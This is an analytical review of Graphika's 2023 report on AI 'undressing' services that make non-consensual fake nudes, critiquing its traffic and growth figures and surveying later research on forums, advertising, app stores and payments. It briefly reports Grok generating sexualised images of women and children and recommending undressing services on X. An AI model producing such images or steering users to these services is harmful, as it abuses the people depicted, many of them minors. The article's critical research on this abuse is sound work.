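# "A Revealing Picture": Graphika's 2023 report on AI undressing services

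## What did the report say had changed by 2023, and why?

*A Revealing Picture*, by Santiago Lakatos, is a report on undressing services, which are websites, apps and chat bots that use artificial intelligence to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It was published on 8 December 2023 by Graphika, a company that maps online communities and the flow of information through them. Graphika's partners include large corporations, universities and human rights organisations. The report is seven pages long, including a final page about Graphika, and covers promotion, link spam, payment and ease of use. Lakatos names no providers in the text ("provider" is Graphika's word for the operator of an undressing service) and makes no policy recommendations. The report is written as a threat briefing. It has no methods section and gives the origin of each figure in only a phrase or a sentence.

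The services produce synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (synthetic NCII), meaning computer-made or altered sexual images of a real person who did not agree to them. "Synthetic" distinguishes these images from leaked or secretly taken photographs. The person shown may never have posed nude. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which maps the technologies behind such images, notes that a yearbook portrait is enough to make one.

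Using these services is quick and requires no technical skill. A visitor to a provider's website or chat group, often signing in with an existing social media account, uploads a photograph and typically gets a few images free. Further images and extra features cost "credits", which customers can buy, or earn when somebody else uses their referral link, a web address that identifies who shared it. Lakatos found that a newcomer could often start making images within minutes without paying up front. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 such websites in July 2024 and found that 19 specialised explicitly in undressing women. Only half mentioned that they expected the user to have the consent of the person in the photograph, and half offered to show that person in a sexual act.

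### From face swaps to DeepNude

In December 2017, Reddit users were making videos that put famous women's faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. Making such a video then took hundreds of images of the target and days of computing time, according to Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*. Reddit banned the forum in February 2018, and many of its members moved to a dedicated site, MrDeepFakes. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) write in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that the site allowed only celebrity targets and charged for customised work. Lakatos describes this kind of work as "a custom service available on niche internet forums".

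DeepNude, a program for Windows and Linux released in June 2019, removed most of the labour. It made a nude from a photograph of a clothed woman in about 30 seconds. The free version put a large watermark over the image, while the $50 version put a small "FAKE" stamp in the corner, which anyone could crop out. Vice's reporters tried it on dozens of photographs and found that it was passably realistic with well-lit pictures of women in bikinis but failed with odd angles. When they gave it a picture of a man, it replaced his trousers with a vulva. Its anonymous creator told them it had been trained on more than 10,000 photographs of nude women because those were easier to find. DeepNude used a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image model in which one network makes pictures and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The creators withdrew the app within days,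 writing that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high", as quoted in the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*.

### Did the trade leave the forums?

The report's main claim is that by 2023 synthetic NCII had moved from those forums to an automated business working at scale. Supporting this requires comparing two periods, but Lakatos mostly measured the later one. The evidence consists of visitor estimates for 34 providers in September 2023 (24 million unique visitors in total), the membership of a set of chat groups that month, and a count of referral links in 2022 and 2023. None of it measures the forums in any year, so the report gives much stronger evidence that the websites were large than that the business had moved to them.

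The automated business was also older than the report might suggest. Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse* (2020) documented a bot on the messaging app Telegram, descended from DeepNude, that undressed women in photographs for anyone with a phone. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, an archive of harms involving AI, the bot was free to use, but users could pay about $1.50 to remove the watermark or skip the queue. By July 2020 its users had targeted at least 100,000 women. A free undressing website drew more than 38 million hits in part of 2021, according to HuffPost's *A Powerful New Deepfake Tool Has Digitally Undressed Thousands Of Women*. Malwarebytes' *When a deepfake “empire” continues to grow* describes a site from the same year, possibly the same one, that used referral schemes and partner agreements to create look-alike sites that could replace any that went down. Free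 samples, paid extras and referrals were therefore all in use two years before Graphika described them. The report recorded growth in the number of providers, from a few conspicuous ones to many.

Three studies from 2026 look at the forums directly. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) followed the anonymous message board 4chan and two unnamed forums for 48 weeks from November 2024. They wanted to know whether activity fell after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepFakes shut down a week later. For each forum, they built a comparison line from sections of the same site devoted to other pornography, weighted so that it tracked the deepfake section before the two events. They then measured the gap that opened between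 the two afterwards.

The request board on 4chan received about 3,300 more posts a week than expected from the comparison line, and the deepfake section of one unnamed site received about 740 more. The 4chan estimate is less reliable because an outage had closed the site for eleven days just before the House vote, and there were too few comparison boards for the test to produce a p-value below 0.10. On the unnamed site, the rise began in March, before either event, which makes its cause less clear. But the cause matters less for Graphika's claim than the fact that the forums were busy and growing in 2025. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also read 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts from the 4chan board and classed 86.1% as requests for synthetic NCII. Posters there used to ask people who knew Photoshop for the same thing. Most of the requests seemed to concern private people, whom the posters described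 as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

Cui and colleagues studied the same board for 41 days in early 2026, examining the pictures as well as the words. In 80,366 posts they counted 24,105 items of synthetic NCII: 15,902 images flagged by automated detectors and all 8,203 videos, which they included after checking a random 200 by hand and finding that over 98% were AI-made sexual content. Of the 24,105 items, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, but this majority is uncertain because their celebrity classifier was right only 88% of the time on a test set of 100 images. The requests are stronger evidence of demand for images of ordinary people, since about three quarters of 16,876 asked for someone who was not famous. Sixty-one regular posters with usernames supplied a fifth of all the material. Some of them appeared to treat their free work as a portfolio and gave contact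 details for private commissions, usually for a fee. Custom work was therefore still available more than two years after the report described the trade as having moved on from it.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of the link between forums and websites. It covers 282,154 comments from a different 4chan board and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, collected over 165 days between June and November 2025. On 4chan, people wanted to run the models themselves. Three quarters of their requests for resources were for tools to make images independently, and 30% of the reactions to links for commercial undressing products were negative. The Reddit communities, by contrast, were a place for providers to find customers. There, 4.7% of submissions mentioned a commercial undressing app, and two thirds of those included a referral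 link.

Medeiros and colleagues also think that people whose image requests go unanswered may either learn to make the images or turn to a commercial service. On the 4chan board they studied, only 62 of 17,702 requests got a response. That is hard to reconcile with Cui and colleagues' finding of a match for 22.6% of requests, though the two teams studied different boards and used different methods. Medeiros and colleagues looked for replies using text alone, while Cui and colleagues searched whole threads for a matching face. By either measure, most people who asked got nothing, and a website that answers everyone in minutes has an obvious appeal to them, but nobody has yet tracked such people from a forum to a website.

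The automated trade developed alongside the forums and draws customers from them, so "moved" is the wrong word. None of the three studies covers the period before November 2024, so they don't show how the two compared in size when Lakatos was writing.

### Open models as the cause

"A Revealing Picture" attributes the growth to the "increasing capability and accessibility" of open-source diffusion models. A diffusion model is trained to remove random noise that its developers have added to pictures. Once it can do that well, it can start from noise alone and remove it step by step, guided by a written description or another image, until a new picture emerges. Inpainting applies the same process to one marked region of a photograph, filling it with something that fits the surroundings and leaving the rest unchanged. Photo editors use this to remove a stranger from a holiday photo. Undressing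 services use it to replace the clothing, and the face and the room behind still look authentic because they come from the original photograph.

An open model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machine. Once it is released, its developer can't refuse requests or filter results, as the developer of a closed model can. Stable Diffusion, the best-known family of open models, appeared in 2022. Lakatos argues that such models let more providers make photorealistic images cheaply and at scale, and that customers use these providers because running a model themselves takes time and sometimes a lot of money.

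The report introduces this explanation with "we assess", a phrase intelligence analysts use to mark a judgement, and offers no data for it. It does not state which models the 34 providers used, what an image cost them to make, or when each of them opened. Open diffusion models cannot have started the automated trade, because the sites and bots of 2020 and 2021 found a mass audience before Stable Diffusion existed. These models could still account for the trade's spread to dozens of providers, which is closer to what Lakatos wrote.

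There is decent evidence that open models made the work easier. DeepNude's creator needed a special collection of nudes, whereas the makers of general image models trained them on enormous collections of pictures from the web. Ding and colleagues list studies that found pornography, non-consensual images and in some cases child sexual abuse material in such collections, including LAION-5B and ImageNet. A provider who downloads a model trained on such data gets one already trained on many images of naked bodies. People can also modify open models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) identified almost 35,000 model variants on two public repositories that were made to depict particular real people. These had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. The paper examined about 2,000 of them more closely, all built on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer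 family of open models, and found that 96% depicted women.

But those files are for people who run models at home, which undressing services save their customers from having to do. The 4chan data doesn't show what commercial services produce either. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to guess which model had made each item, and attributed about 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, another open model. They left out pictures in which only the clothing had changed, because detectors handle those badly, so the best attribution study omits the typical product of the trade that Graphika described. Gibson and colleagues examined the services themselves, but recorded only what the sites advertised, because they thought it unethical to upload anyone's photograph. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of 181 websites by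 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, states that such tools typically run on Stable Diffusion or Flux, but it gives this as background and not as something its researchers established site by site.

The explanation is probably right about 2023, though the evidence is mostly indirect. It is now dated, because a closed model with weak safeguards turns out to work about as well as an open one for making sexualised images. In December 2025, X users made thousands of such images of women and girls with Grok, xAI's closed model. In the 4chan comments that Medeiros and colleagues collected, Grok accounted for 12.9% of all mentions of models, and the open model Stable Diffusion for 11.7%.

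### The forecast

Lakatos ended the key findings by predicting that the growing prominence of these services would "very likely" lead to more non-consensual nude images, targeted harassment, sextortion (the threat to publish intimate images unless the victim pays or complies) and child sexual abuse material. Some of this had already begun. Links below the prediction lead to an ABC News story about apps and fake nudes of young girls, a public notice from the FBI's internet crime centre, and a Business Insider report on a man in South Korea imprisoned for making sexual images of children with AI.

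The prediction gave no number or date, so it is hard to prove wrong. Later counts are consistent with it. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports since 2023 from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries of pupils using undressing tools on classmates, with at least 600 identified victims. They also cite more than 30,000 reports in 2025 to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children about users who tried to generate child sexual abuse material by uploading pictures or typing prompts. Those reports concern attempts, and they are not limited to undressing services.

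## How large was the trade, and how sound are the report's numbers?

Of the report's three measures, only the count of posts carrying referral links covers more than one period, so it is the only evidence of growth. All three depend on a list of providers that Graphika compiled, and Lakatos does not explain how. The report gives no search terms, no rule for what qualified as an undressing service, and no estimate of how many Graphika missed.

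### 24 million visitors

The most quoted figure, over 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers' websites in September 2023, comes from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. ISD, which used the same tool in 2026, warns that Similarweb's figures are modelled approximations, good for judging scale and proportion but not for precise counts. Similarweb had no traffic data for 21 of the 181 sites on ISD's list, either because they had few visitors or because its tracking sources provided too little data. Such gaps have little effect on a total dominated by a few big sites.

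A larger uncertainty is whether the total counts the same people more than once. A unique visitor is a person or device that came to a site at least once in the month, however often it came back. Someone who used up the free images on one site and moved on to two more would appear three times in a simple sum of the sites' visitors. Lakatos does not state whether the total corrects for this, but the wording reads like a sum. The free images also gave people a reason to try several sites. If the total is a simple sum and the average visitor tried two of the 34 sites, the real number of people would be 12 million.

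On the day the report came out, Murphy (2023) wrote in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*, a Bloomberg story that Fortune also ran, that "24 million people visited undressing websites". Nothing in the report supports the word "people". Nor is a visitor necessarily a user, since the figure includes reporters, researchers and anyone who looked at the home page and left.

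The total also leaves out anyone who used only a Telegram bot, a phone app, or a website other than the 34 Graphika had found. Nobody has measured the size of this undercount or of the overcount described earlier.

The providers' claims are a weak check on the report's numbers because they were advertisements, and the providers had reason to exaggerate. The report reproduces a home page advertising over 100,000 users a day, which would mean about 3 million visits a month. The 34 sites averaged about 700,000 visitors, so this would have been one of the largest. Lakatos told Murphy about a service that advertised "more than a thousand users per day", which is either a far smaller site or the same one with the figure misstated by a factor of 100.

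### The 2,408% rise

For the growth figure, Graphika used Meltwater, a company that monitors news and social media. It searched Reddit and X for posts and comments containing referral links to 34 websites and 52 Telegram channels. Lakatos reports 1,280 of them in 2022 and over 32,100 in 2023 "so far". The percentage follows from those two totals:

(32,100 − 1,280) ÷ 1,280 = 24.08, an increase of 2,408%

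In other words, there were about 25 times as many posts. But this compares a full year with part of another. The report's chart of the same data stops in September. If the total stops there too, the monthly rate went from about 107 posts to about 3,570, which is 33 times as many. If Graphika kept counting until it published in early December, the later monthly rate was about 27 times the earlier one. Either way, the published percentage understates the change in the monthly rate.

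The report also describes the rise in two ways that mean different things. In the body text, the rise is "year-on-year", which fits the totals. In the key findings, links have increased by more than 2,000% "since the beginning of 2023", which would mean comparing January with a later month. The two totals cannot show how much the volume rose within the year. Murphy wrote that links had increased more than 2,400% since the start of the year, combining the second description with the more exact number, and ISD repeated the key finding in 2026.

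In 2022, Graphika's search found only about three and a half posts a day across two of the world's largest platforms. In 2023, it found roughly 118 a day, if the count ends in September. A handful of automated accounts could post that many, so the percentage increase could be huge even if the number of providers or customers barely changed.

The list is also probably biased. Judging from the dates of the data, Graphika seems to have drawn it up in 2023. A service that advertised heavily in 2022 and then closed would probably be missing, and the 2022 total would be too low because it would exclude that service's links. Posts that moderators deleted before the search could also make the total too low if Meltwater doesn't keep them.

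If the search missed half of the links posted in 2022, the true increase was about 1,150%. If it missed 90%, the increase was about 150%, and if it missed 96%, there was no increase. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the number of links rose, but the widely quoted percentage could be several times too high.

A smaller problem is that the number of providers is unclear. The text refers to 34 websites and 52 Telegram channels, 86 addresses in all, but the chart's caption refers to "the websites of 72" providers. The numbers would agree if 14 providers had both a website and a channel, but this is a guess and does not explain why the caption mentions only websites.

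Puglielli and Craanen's study for ISD, *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (2025), provides a partial check on Graphika's numbers from different data. They searched social media, forums, blogs and review sites for mentions of 31 undressing tools between June 2020 and July 2025, and found 410,592, about 70% of them on X. Mentions rose sharply in mid-2023, which they attribute to suspected automated advertising because the accounts had similar usernames and reposted the same material in bulk. The highest monthly count they quote for X is 29,126 mentions of only about four tools, nearly as many as Graphika found in total over most of a year.

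Mentions are a much looser measure than referral links because they include complaints and news. One spike on Tumblr came from a post criticising the tools after a woman had described being a victim. The list covers only tools that were active in 2025, so it too misses services that had closed by then. The data still support Graphika's finding that advertising surged in 2023, and they suggest that a few heavy advertisers could account for much of the surge.

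### The Telegram groups

The third figure is that 52 Telegram groups used to reach these services had at least 1 million users as of September 2023, an average of about 19,000 each. Lakatos gives no source for it, but Telegram displays the size of public groups, so Graphika may have added up those numbers.

If so, someone who joined five groups counts five times, as with the websites. The membership count also includes people who joined months earlier and never came back, whereas Similarweb's estimate covers only people who visited in September. Many members had presumably visited the websites too, so adding the million to the 24 million would count them twice.

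Choosing the right groups is hard. For its 2026 survey, ISD collected 901 possible Telegram channels from links in social media posts and scored each one against a list of terms. It kept 148 and rejected 695 as irrelevant and 58 as weak matches, which were mostly ordinary channels about AI news. Graphika may have checked its 52 groups carefully, but readers can't tell from the report.

### Later counts

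Several organisations have counted traffic to undressing websites since 2023. Graphika gave the Financial Times a new figure of over 32 million visits worldwide "in September", and repeated it on its own site in *Explicit AI Deepfakes* (2024). The post does not give the year, but it is dated 3 December 2024, so the figure is for September 2024. The post also does not give the number of sites.

In July 2025 Lakatos returned to the subject as lead author of an investigation for Indicator, a two-person publication that reports on online deception. The team reviewed 85 websites by hand, took traffic and technical data from outside services, and made what it believed was the first estimate of the trade's revenue. The 85 sites had about 18.5 million visitors a month. A later article, Indicator (2025), found that ten of the leading sites had over 10 million visits in October 2025.

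Puglielli and Craanen began with tools ISD already knew about and used a Similarweb feature that suggests similar sites. This gave them 31 websites with a combined 20.7 million visits in May 2025. The smallest had 375 visits and the largest almost 4 million. They call these numbers "unique visits" in one place and "visits" in another, but their description of the method suggests they mean visits.

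ISD's 2026 survey used a wider search. Its researchers ran queries on Google, Bing and Yahoo, followed links from the results, collected more links from social media, and checked by hand that each site could make sexualised images from an uploaded photograph. This left 181 sites, which averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month.

| Source | Period | Sites | Visitors a month | Visits a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
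| Lakatos, 2023 report | September 2023 | 34 | over 24 million | not given |
| Graphika | September 2024 | not given | not given | over 32 million |
| Lakatos, for Indicator | published July 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million | not given |
| Puglielli and Craanen | May 2025 | 31 | not given | 20.7 million |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | not given | over 10 million |
| ISD, all sites | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181, with data for 160 | 40.1 million | not given |
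| ISD, ten largest | December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 | not given | about 54 million |

The visitor totals probably differ because the studies used different lists of sites. If the totals tracked the size of the trade, it would have shrunk by a quarter in less than two years and then more than doubled within one. ISD found 31 tools in one study and 181 in another less than a year later. The second team looked harder and counted more kinds of tool, and nobody thinks the trade grew sixfold in between.

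The main reason to keep the 40.1 million figure separate from the others is that ISD used a wider definition. It included face-swap tools, video generators, general image editors and programs for changing clothes in pictures, some of which the fashion industry uses. These sites could all produce sexualised images, often because they had no safeguards against it, but Similarweb cannot separate the visitors who did that from those who were editing ordinary photographs. The busiest site alone had over 9 million visitors a month. If it is a general editor, more than a fifth of the total may have little to do with undressing.

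ISD nevertheless cites Graphika's figures and concludes that the market "appears to have grown even further" in scale and sophistication. The two visitor totals are poor evidence for this, though it may well be true. The period ISD measured also included the uproar over Grok in January 2026, which could have led curious people to look for similar tools. Puglielli and Craanen describe something similar in 2021, when Google searches for one service jumped after a British MP called for a ban on it.

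Graphika's September figures for 2023 and 2024 can't be compared directly, because the first counts visitors and the second counts visits, including repeat visits by the same person. The increase of a third, from 24 million to 32 million, may therefore not reflect growth in the number of visitors. The ten largest sites on ISD's list had about 54 million visits a month, while all the sites on the list had 40.1 million visitors, so people visited those ten at least 1.3 times a month on average. If that also held in September 2024, Graphika's 32 million visits came from at most about 24 million visitors, the same as a year before. The ratio comes from different sites more than a year later, so this doesn't prove that the trade stood still, but Graphika's figures are compatible with no growth.

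The closest to a like-for-like comparison is Indicator's count of visits to ten sites, which rose by 4% in six months. Traffic to one of the ten more than doubled from its average for December 2024 to May 2025, so combined visits to the other nine probably fell. If Indicator picked the sites because they were at the top in October, the 4% may overstate growth, because the count would leave out sites that had recently fallen out of the top group.

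Leaving aside ISD's broader list, the counts for 2024 and 2025 are in the tens of millions of visits a month. San Francisco's 2024 lawsuit cited 200 million visits over half a year, or about 33 million a month. Graphika's figure of 24 million visitors is on a similar scale, which is a good reason to trust it as an order of magnitude.

Since the end of 2025, though, traffic to undressing websites has captured less of the total use of AI to make sexualised images. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Those images would not have added to the website visits in the table.

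### How many people do the images show?

Traffic figures can't show how many people have been depicted. One visitor may make no images, another may make fifty of the same classmate, and a third may make images of a whole year group. Image counts have a similar weakness, because CCDH's 3 million images could show far fewer than 3 million people. The only direct approach is to ask people whether someone has made such images of them, and most recent surveys have asked teenagers.

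Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for its report *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). The survey ran online in October 2024 and included just over 700 people aged 13 to 17, according to Thred's *Study reveals explicit deepfakes are rife among US teens*. Among the teenagers, 6% said they had been direct victims of deepfake nudes, and 10% personally knew someone who had. Six per cent of 700 is about 42 people, so chance alone could shift the result by a couple of points either way. The headline of Thorn's press release, *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes* (2025), gives a higher figure than the 10% in the report's abstract, possibly because it includes the 18- to 20-year-olds.

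The largest survey is UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), carried out with Interpol and ECPAT, a network of groups working against the sexual exploitation of children. In each of 11 countries, interviewers visited households and spoke to about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 and about 1,000 parents or carers. The samples were nationally representative. In some countries, 1 in 25 children, or about 40 of those interviewed in each, said someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

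UNICEF's statement that "at least 1.2 million children" disclosed this is a slip much like Bloomberg's 24 million people. The survey reached about 11,000 children. UNICEF got 1.2 million by applying each country's rate to its population of children online, and such an estimate can be too high as well as too low. Indicator's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*, gives the number as "as many as 1.2 million", which turns UNICEF's minimum into a maximum.

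Other surveys have found much higher rates. Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens* describes a George Mason University study in which more than a third of 557 English-speaking Americans aged 13 to 18 reported that someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without their consent. Lakatos noted in the Indicator investigation that one in five young people in Spain told Save the Children they had been the target of a deepfake nude while still minors. The gap between the two American surveys, 6% and more than a third, is far too wide to be chance, since they covered nearly the same age group. Differences in how each team recruited respondents and worded questions could explain much of it.

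UNICEF's survey is the best of these because of its sampling, and Thorn's is the more cautious of the two American ones. Neither can link a victim to an undressing website, since the images could have come from an app, a chatbot or someone's own computer. Both also depend on victims knowing what has happened, and Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Murphy that many never find out. All of these surveys concern young people, whereas the requests on 4chan were often for pictures of wives, girlfriends and coworkers.

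## How did the services find customers and take payment?

In 2023 customers typically came across undressing services on large social media platforms. Providers kept accounts there to draw people to their own websites, or to the messaging services Telegram and Discord, where they made and sold the images. Lakatos found that some providers openly offered "undressing" and posted pictures of people they claimed to have undressed, while others presented themselves as AI art services and put related search terms in their profiles. The 2023 report also mentions influencer marketing, but its only example is a set of Instagram accounts that collected other people's content and put referral links in their posts and profiles. It gives no follower numbers and does not state whether providers paid these accounts.

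Customers did some of the advertising because every service Graphika identified rewarded referrals with credits. Accounts replied to posts containing certain keywords, and someone who asked under a news story where to find the app might receive many links. Many of these accounts showed signs of automation, while others seemed to belong to real users. Some services' administrators told users how to make such comments more visible. ISD found a similar arrangement on TikTok in 2026, where a few account holders said they got free credits for each video they posted about a tool.

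Some providers also pay cash through affiliate programmes, which give outsiders a share of the revenue from the customers they bring in. ISD found dedicated affiliate or referral pages on at least 12 of its 181 sites. One service offers up to 40%, paid weekly in a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar, and claims to have paid out over $2.6 million. If the figure is true, affiliates brought in sales of at least $6.5 million. However, Patane (2026), in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, Graphika's follow-up to the 2023 report, could not verify what appears to be the same claim, and the service has a reason to inflate it to recruit more affiliates. Unlike credits, which are useful only to people who want images, cash also attracts marketers who will promote anything that pays.

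### Spam, adverts and planted text

The largest operation that Patane describes is a network of about 45,000 X accounts, very likely automated or inauthentic, which posted more than 74,000 times between April 2025 and February 2026. Every post promoted the same service and followed one of 16 templates. The network's post count is more than twice the 32,100 posts that Graphika counted in 2023 for 86 websites and Telegram channels, though the two counts used different search tools and criteria.

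It is less clear that anyone read these posts. Patane found that the ten accounts that posted most in the last week of February 2026 had almost no followers and got little or no engagement. Some advertising on X does better. In ISD's sample, promotional posts with video averaged 891 engagements, compared with 21 for text-only posts, and the most successful post got more than 33,500.

The services buy adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Patane identified four networks of Facebook pages that ran them between August 2025 and March 2026. The pages commonly had the names of invented people and almost nothing on their timelines, and the adverts only hinted at what the services did. One network advertised four different services, which suggested to Patane that it was for hire. There is some support for this in *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads*, published in July 2026 by the Tech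 Transparency Project, a group that investigates large technology companies. The group found 43 pages that had run more than 7,600 adverts for apps that could undress women. The pages listed GatherOne, an agency that Meta authorises to place adverts for Chinese clients, as the advertiser and payer. GatherOne later told the group that it had stopped accepting new advertising accounts for such apps.

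Indicator found more than 25,000 adverts for undressing services on Meta's platforms in 2025. Its *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (2026) found at least 11,336 more since February. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of these, but over half of the 11,336 promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to the company. The lower number for 2026 doesn't show a decline, because the two counts cover different lengths of time and both are minimums. Both counts also include copies of the same advert, which can run hundreds of times. Some of the sites advertised in late 2025 and early 2026 appeared to be scams that never produced the promised nudes.

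Other marketers targeted search engines. Between August and October 2025, Patane saw Google results linking to promotional PDFs on dozens of university and government websites, including Harvard Business School's. Somebody had planted them there, very likely because search engines treat such sites as trustworthy. Patane also found 54 public chats on an AI platform in which users had requested promotional articles, with prompts such as "ready to rank on Google". Twenty-two of the chats promoted the same service as the X network, and 44 linked to a single profile that advertised AI companion and adult sites, so, as on X, very few people may have produced much of the material.

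### How much does social media matter?

ISD's traffic data suggest that social media is not the main source of customers, despite all this activity. ISD used Similarweb's estimates to break down 161 million visits to the ten most popular sites on its list between December 2025 and February 2026. Direct visits made up 52.5% of the total, unpaid search results 25%, links from other websites 16.1%, social platforms 3.6% and display adverts 2.7%.

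That 3.6% comes to about 5.8 million visits in three months. YouTube sent the most, 1.82 million, and X came second with 1.3 million. Patane found 25 YouTube channels with videos about discount codes for undressing services or about installing modified apps, which makes YouTube's lead less surprising. Patane could not establish whether the people behind the channels worked with the services.

The percentages show how people reached the sites on each visit, which may not be how they first heard of them. If someone sees a site's name in a TikTok video and types it into Google, the visit counts as search traffic. TikTok sent the ten sites only 3,812 visits in three months, although ISD found numerous videos there promoting undressing tools. Either almost none of the videos' viewers went to the sites, or they arrived by another route.

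"Direct" traffic includes people who type in an address or use a bookmark, but traffic analysts generally also count visits whose origin they can't determine, such as many that start in messaging apps. If an advert sends people through an intermediate website, the data may not show which platform the advert ran on.

Repeat visits further distort the traffic figures. A man who follows a link on X once and comes back nine times from a bookmark adds one social visit and nine direct ones. According to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026), the most popular services appear to have customers who return regularly, and they often find new ones through adult websites and content creators. Adverts on Meta typically promote smaller services, with tens of thousands of visits or downloads a month.

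A small service can get nearly all its traffic from social media. 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic* describes one whose three web addresses had about 240,000 visitors between them. Nine in ten came from Facebook or Instagram, again by Similarweb's estimate. Cases like this don't show up in ISD's average, which covers ten big sites. Social media probably matters most to new or small services, while the biggest could lose it and keep most of their traffic, at least for a while.

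Search is probably a more important source of new customers for the big sites. When ISD's researchers searched for undressing apps on Google, Bing and Yahoo, all three returned links to such apps on the first page. Many of the top results were articles recommending particular tools, some on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. Six AI chatbots refused to provide a list. One of them was Grok, but Patane saw it recommend and link to undressing services in public replies on X.

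### Signing in and staying online

Signing in with an existing social media account was still common two years after the 2023 report. In the 2025 investigation that Lakatos led, 53 of the 85 websites offered sign-in through Google. Few sites checked users' ages. Of the 163 that ISD could reach from the UK in April 2026, two checked that users were adults, 61 asked them to click a button saying they were, and 100 did neither.

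The sites also depend on large companies to stay online. Lakatos's team inspected source code and concluded that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites. Cloudflare's network sits between a website and its visitors, speeding up delivery and absorbing attacks. ISD found that 104 of 181 sites used it. ISD stressed that nothing suggests these suppliers know what they are supporting. If a supplier withdrew, many sites could be disrupted at once, though ISD expects operators would quickly move to another.

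There are also fewer businesses than websites, so counts of sites, such as Graphika's 34 or ISD's 181, may overstate the number of competitors. ISD closely examined 28 of the busier sites and found at least 12 groups of web addresses in which identical site icons suggested a shared operator. Some operators use different sites to appeal to different audiences, and those with several sites can keep selling if they lose one address.

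### The app stores

The 2023 report mentions apps only in passing, as one of the places providers sent customers. By 2026 apps were a large part of the subject. That January, the Tech Transparency Project published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. Its researchers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and tested the apps that came up, along with apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. They used AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. They found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show a clothed woman naked, partly naked or in something like a bikini. Thirty-eight were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. The group's later description of "more than 100" counts some of them twice.

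The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published in April, looked at how people find the apps. Researchers typed seven terms into each store and tested the top ten results for each. About 40% of the apps could undress women or show them scantily clad: 18 of 46 in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's. Both stores also displayed adverts for such apps, and their autocomplete suggestions led to more. The terms included "deepnude" and "adult AI" but also "face swap", which people also use to find other kinds of apps, so the 40% combines explicit searches with more general ones.

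AppMagic, an app analytics firm, estimated that the January apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue over their lifetimes, but nobody knows what share of that revenue came from people who used them for undressing. Many were general image editors, video generators or face-swap apps, and some of their developers told the group that they had never intended them for undressing anyone. The problem is even more obvious in the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), published in October. Test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 apps with 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. That is more than 30 times the revenue in either earlier report, probably because the new list included some extremely popular general apps. The finding about a child's access doesn't depend on these totals.

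Removing the openly labelled apps appears to have partly worked. ISD found numerous undressing apps in both stores in March 2026 and none in June, using the same search terms. Early in June, Indicator reported that Apple and Google had removed 43 apps it had flagged. But searches for obvious terms would miss apps that avoid them. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation from that autumn into a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains. Many posed as everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaches and showed their sexual features only to some users. Adverts led people to the apps in the official stores, where they could pay through Apple and Google. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that investigators traced the network to Chinese developers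 and a company in Hong Kong.

### Prices and payment

In 2023 customers could also spend their credits on sharper images, changes to a person's apparent age or body, and AI-generated replacement of a chosen part of the photograph. Lakatos found prices from $1.99 for one credit to $299 for a package that included API access, with which a buyer could build a separate site or bot that sent requests to the provider's system. The report does not include the number of people who bought this package.

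ISD found in 2026 that sites typically gave away one to five images, then charged 10 to 50 cents for each additional one. Credit bundles mostly cost $9.99 to $49.99, and monthly subscriptions $9.99 to $19.99. ISD concludes that competition has driven prices down. This is plausible, and if one credit bought one image in 2023, the price fell by at least 75% from $1.99. But $1.99 was the price of a single credit, and providers usually charge less per credit in a bundle. Elsewhere in the study, ISD gives "as little as $1 per picture" as a low price, which is inconsistent with 10 cents. Providers also define credits differently, and a video or a sharper picture can use several.

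Payment methods have changed since 2023, when many services took cards through PayPal and Stripe, or cryptocurrency through processors such as Coinbase Commerce. Others sold credits through the crowdfunding site Patreon or through subscriptions to other adult websites. Lakatos thought this might be a way to avoid notice by payment companies that prohibit the trade. A few services ran marketplaces where users could sell credits and images to one another.

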